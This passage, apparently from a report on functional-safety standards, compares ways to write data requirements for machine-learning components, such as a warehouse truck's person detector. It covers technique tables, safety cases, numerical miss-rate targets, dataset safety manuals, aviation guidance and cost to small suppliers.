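The most familiar design would add a table of data measures to Part 3. An annex to TR 5469 already lists measures from AIST, the Japanese institute, graded low, middle or high. The measures in this table come from that annex, but the SIL columns are invented. HR means highly recommended and R means recommended.

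| Data measure | SIL 1 | SIL 2 | SIL 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples of every attribute linked to a major risk | HR | HR | HR |
| Examples of every pair of values linked to a particularly relevant risk | R | HR | HR |
| Comparison of the data with the expected frequency of each condition | R | HR | HR |
| A coverage standard, such as pairs or triples, set separately for each risk | – | R | HR |
| A search for unwanted correlations within each condition | – | R | HR |

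A clause for the truck might read:

> For SIL 2, the test set shall contain every pair of conditions that the hazard analysis links to a missed person, and shall show at least 30 different people for each pair.

With a table, a developer knows what to budget for before the project starts, and two assessors will look for the same things. But a developer can follow the table without achieving much. Without the minimum of 30 people, for example, 16 images could contain every pair in the truck's ODD. The minimum helps, but no experiment has established that 30 is right for SIL 2 or that 100 would be right for SIL 3.

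The AIST measures also contain a loophole. When developers cannot get enough training data for a case, they may loosen the coverage requirement, record the change and check the case in system tests. The lowest grade includes this option, and the higher grades add measures without removing it. A standard that copied the annex would need to close the loophole for dangerous conditions.

Tables also become outdated. The 2010 edition will have been in force for about 17 years when its successor appears, and a data technique chosen today may look poor long before the next revision.

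### Properties to show at each stage

TR 5469's three-stage principle lets the developer choose the techniques. The stages are acquiring data, inducing knowledge from the data (which includes training), and processing inputs to produce outputs. For each stage, the developer chooses desirable properties, breaks them into topics and finds methods that address each topic. These methods lead to acceptance criteria, and the developer has to show in an overall argument that the criteria are consistent with a general principle of acceptable risk, such as making the risk as low as reasonably practicable.

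For the truck, the requirement could have one clause per stage:

For data acquisition, a standard could require that the images come from the same type of camera the truck uses and include every dangerous condition in the ODD. For training, the developer would have to show, for each dangerous condition, that adding more images no longer reduces the miss rate. In operation, the truck would have to stop when it leaves the conditions for which the developer has test results.

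The developer can meet these clauses with whatever methods work best at the time. The training clause resembles the National Academies report's recommendation to plot accuracy against the amount of training data. Designers can use the curve to estimate how many images they need, then weigh the cost of collecting them against the cost of handling the remaining errors elsewhere in the machine. The clause is limited, though, because a miss rate can stop falling while it is still far too high.

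TR 5469's examples show how loose this design can become. For a car camera that uses machine learning, the report lists dataset coverage and distribution but sets no minimum for either. For the warehouse platform, it considers the risk that the place of use differs from the place of training. It does this under the training and output stages but not under data acquisition, where the problem is easiest to prevent by choosing where to take pictures. It then puts the platform in Class II because methods exist for every property. Since methods nearly always exist, a standard also has to define what result is good enough.

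### A safety argument with no fixed methods

Some people who work on standards favour a safety case. In their 2024 presentation *AI and Functional safety*, Myklebust, Lundteigen and Flehmig describe IEC 61508 as somewhat outdated on AI and TR 5469 as merely informative. They suggest a safety case as the solution because it lets a developer argue as in a court of law and include evidence that no standard mentions. UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, provides a precedent by requiring evidence and reasoning for every safety claim.

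> The manufacturer shall argue, with evidence, that the training and test data fit the customer's warehouse closely enough for the stopping function, and shall answer the strongest reasons to think they do not.

This clause directly addresses relevance and makes it harder to reuse the same argument for every customer. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025), which adapts AMLAS to systems that learn by trial and error, repeats the AMLAS warning that safety arguments are meaningful only in the context of the wider system and its operation.

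This design makes assessments inconsistent, because "closely enough" means whatever the assessor accepts. One assessor may ask for 300 images of kneeling people while another accepts 30, and a manufacturer can choose the more lenient one. The design also favours companies that can afford to hire people who write good arguments.

### A numerical performance target

A standard could instead set a limit on missed people and leave the developer to decide how to meet it:

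> For each of the 12 most dangerous pairs of conditions, the detector shall miss at most 5% of the people the laser scanner misses, shown with 95% confidence.

Such a target would have caught the bad detectors in the Amazon warehouse trial if the test had taken place on site. The other three designs might have passed all three detectors, because the detectors had the same training images. The clause also follows the National Academies report in setting a separate accuracy target for each scenario, so good results in bright aisles cannot offset failures in dim ones.

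The difficulty is the amount of testing. Each pair needs 59 encounters without a miss, or 708 in total if no encounter counts towards two pairs. A detector that really misses only 1% has a 55% chance of passing for one pair, but its chance of passing for all 12 is:

0.99⁷⁰⁸ ≈ 0.0008, or less than 1 in 1,000

Allowing four misses per pair raises the number of encounters to 181 per pair and 2,172 in total, about three times as many as the stricter test needs. The same detector would then pass about 64% of the time, whereas the stricter test usually rejects good detectors.

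According to the IET guidance, testing alone is unlikely to demonstrate even the lowest failure rates in functional-safety standards, and other arguments are needed. Some engineers also object on principle to assigning failure rates to software. A more practical problem is that a test covers only the conditions its designers thought to include.

For the truck, the numerical limit should count most, because it is checked on the trained model. The data properties should determine which conditions the test includes, and a short argument should explain why the list is complete enough. A table of techniques is most useful for routine matters, such as keeping a code number for each person, where developers have little reason to invent their own solutions.

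### A dataset with its own safety manual

IEC 61508 already requires the supplier of a reusable component to provide a safety manual. The 2025 draft of Part 3 from IEC devotes an annex to manuals for software, covering their purpose, contents and the justification of the claims in them. A company that sells warehouse images could supply something similar, as in this invented example:

| Entry | Invented content |
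|---|---|
| Version | 3.2, with a digital fingerprint that changes if anyone alters a file |
| Camera | One model, 0.4 m above the floor, fixed exposure |
| Valid conditions | Indoor aisles, 50 lux or more, people upright or bending |
| Known gaps | Nobody lying down; kneeling people only in bright light |
| People | 412 adults, with the number for each combination of conditions |
| Labels | Two annotators per image; 1.8% of people missing in a checked sample |
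| Excluded uses | Estimating a miss rate for any particular site |

The truck's developer could see at once that this dataset does not cover people kneeling in the customer's dim aisles. Similarly, ISO/PAS 8800, the car industry's document, emphasises two-way links between each AI safety requirement and the matching dataset requirements, according to *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*. A manual would help with the dataset side of these links when the data comes from an outside source.

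Each dataset's manual should list the combinations of conditions the data covers, so that customers can tell what two datasets cover together. If one dataset covers dim aisles and another covers kneeling people, the two together may still contain nobody kneeling in a dim aisle. The manual should make no claim about a safety integrity level (SIL), because the supplier cannot know which model a customer will train or how well it will work.

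### What aviation is doing

Aviation regulators have gone further than the machinery standards in writing objectives for data. EASA's *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* combines required properties with suggested techniques. Three of its objectives bear directly on relevance:

| Objective | What the applicant should do |
|---|---|
| DM-01 | Identify data sources and collect data in accordance with the ODD |
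| DM-06 | Divide the data into training, validation and test sets that meet the independence requirements |
| DM-07 | Verify throughout the process that the data meets its requirements, including those on completeness and representativeness |

To check completeness, EASA suggests dividing the ranges of the operating conditions into boxes and counting the data points in each. To check representativeness, it suggests standard statistical tests for simple measurements such as altitude and, for images, a program that estimates whether a dataset matches the intended conditions. Applicants should set their requirements before choosing a technique, so that they do not justify a result after seeing it. EASA adds that judging completeness usually takes extensive expert work on each case.

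The definition of representativeness is ambiguous in a way that an industrial standard should avoid. It requires data sampled "uniformly (according to the right distribution)". "Uniformly" could mean equal numbers for every condition, while "the right distribution" suggests the frequencies that occur in use. For the truck, a quarter of the people in the set would be kneeling under the first reading, and 1 in 200 under the second.

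These objectives are guidance, but EASA is basing new rules on them. It published its first proposal in November 2025 and planned a second for 2026 to adapt the general framework to particular areas of aviation, according to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025).

Industry is writing a companion standard, known as ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the European working group's page, still lists it as a draft, with a target publication date of 31 December 2026. SAE International & EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation by the joint committee, gives an earlier target of June 2026. The first American ballot drew about 1,800 comments.

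The first issue covers only models that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before use. It also goes no higher than development assurance level C, the level for failures with "major" effects, so manufacturers cannot use it where a failure could be hazardous or catastrophic. Within this limit, a failure's effect on safety determines which objectives the developer must meet and which documents they must produce.

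Aviation normally classifies a failure that could kill even a few people as at least hazardous. A detector that was the workers' only protection from the truck would therefore probably be above the ceiling. It might qualify if there were also an independent laser scanner, because aviation practice can allow lower assurance levels for components that back each other up. Machinery standards could copy this ceiling more easily than the data objectives, many of which still depend on methods under research.

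### The case for keeping learned components out

Some critics would go further and keep learned components out of demanding safety functions. *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that railways do not currently use AI for tasks such as detecting obstacles on the track, because lives are at stake and there is "no room for errors". As a principle, this would rule out every safety system, because even SIL 4 allows occasional failures, which the paper puts at one in 100,000 years.

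The National Academies report finds that today's learned components are not yet good enough for safety-critical use, because their statistical assumptions give too little weight to rare events. Some of these assumptions cannot be checked before deployment, including the assumption that the training data varies in every way that will matter. The report calls for components with verified accuracy throughout their operating domain, and for machines that act cautiously when a component's output is uncertain.

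The IET guidance also questions whether AI could be trusted to replace conventional safety systems, although it accepts that AI may be justified where an occasional wrong decision has minor consequences or where AI detects threats that nothing else can. Myklebust and colleagues expect AI to be used in the safety functions of process plants only in rare cases. Their main examples of AI use are assistants that help engineers analyse hazards or classify failures.

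A complete ban would exclude the truck's detector, which could catch most of the people the scanner misses. The scanner alone allows ten dangerous failures per million hours, ten times the limit. A critic can fairly reply that a fence or a lower speed would provide the same protection and require far less evidence, and in many warehouses that is the right choice. The ban is harder to defend where people and trucks have to share an aisle and the scanner cannot detect an arm or a load above its beam.

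A ban could also lead the manufacturer to sell the detector as a convenience that slows the truck early, which would keep it out of the safety assessment. Workers would come to rely on it even though no data requirement applied. A better rule would forbid a learned component from being the only protection above SIL 1, and would require data evidence wherever the safety calculation includes risk reduction from that component.

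### Cost, small suppliers and secret data

Data evidence has a large fixed cost. Suppose a training set with full records costs €300,000, and the survey and tests at each site cost another €15,000. A supplier with 200 sites would pay €16,500 per site, while one with five sites would pay €75,000. Digital Watch's *EU aviation regulator opens debate on AI oversight and safety* reports a similar concern that EASA's framework may demand significant investment from companies with limited resources.

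Small suppliers also have less influence on the rules. Myklebust and colleagues observe that committee leadership has moved from consultants to large companies, with convenors from Siemens and NVIDIA for IEC 61508 and from NVIDIA for TR 5469. In aviation, staff from Airbus and Thales chair the European working group. These companies have the expertise, and other members also influence decisions, but a requirement that seems modest to a large company may be unaffordable for a firm with 20 employees.

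A standard should require the same evidence from small firms as from large ones, because their trucks are just as dangerous to workers. Shared datasets with safety manuals would spread the fixed cost across firms, but each firm would still need its own site test because that can't be shared.

Confidentiality can also make this evidence difficult to share. TR 5469 acknowledges that a high degree of transparency can conflict with privacy, security and intellectual property, and the IET guidance notes that pre-trained models may be too sensitive to share. A supplier's images may also show a customer's goods and staff. The standard could require suppliers to give customers only the safety manual, but let the assessor inspect the images and rerun the counts on the supplier's premises. Digital fingerprints would show whether the supplier had changed the files afterwards. If a supplier refused this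 inspection, the assessor would have to treat the training data as unknown.

More requirements can also produce more documents without more safety. SMIRK needed 34 items for a simulated car on an empty road, and nobody knows how many of them would have prevented an accident. EASA warns that the themes of its framework work best together, not as separate checklists. A standard should require a document only if some possible content would stop the truck from being released.

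### Finding out which design works

No experiment has compared these four designs. A standards body could run one by collecting detectors whose miss rates on site are known and giving their evidence files to groups of assessors. Each group would apply a different design without seeing the site results. The standards body would then count the unsafe detectors each group accepted, the safe ones it rejected, and the hours it worked.

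Such a trial need not be very large. If assessors accept 40% of unsafe detectors under one design and 20% under another, about 80 independent judgments per design would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Comparing all four designs would take at least 320 judgments on unsafe detectors, plus a similar number on safe ones. The hardest part would be finding manufacturers willing to share evidence for detectors that failed.

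Agreement between assessors would be useful to measure, but it could easily be mistaken for evidence that their judgments are correct. The National Academies report suggests having several teams write requirements independently and treating good agreement as a sign that the requirements are valid. If a standard used tables of techniques, however, assessors might all agree that a dataset had every required pair and approve a detector that misses kneeling workers.

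Results from service would be more convincing. Manufacturers could publish the miss rate they expected at certification alongside the rate measured on labelled samples from the first year. If detectors approved under one design regularly had miss rates several times higher than expected, while those approved under another stayed close, the standard's writers would have a reason to choose the second. They would need records from many sites, because new lamps could explain the whole difference at a single warehouse.
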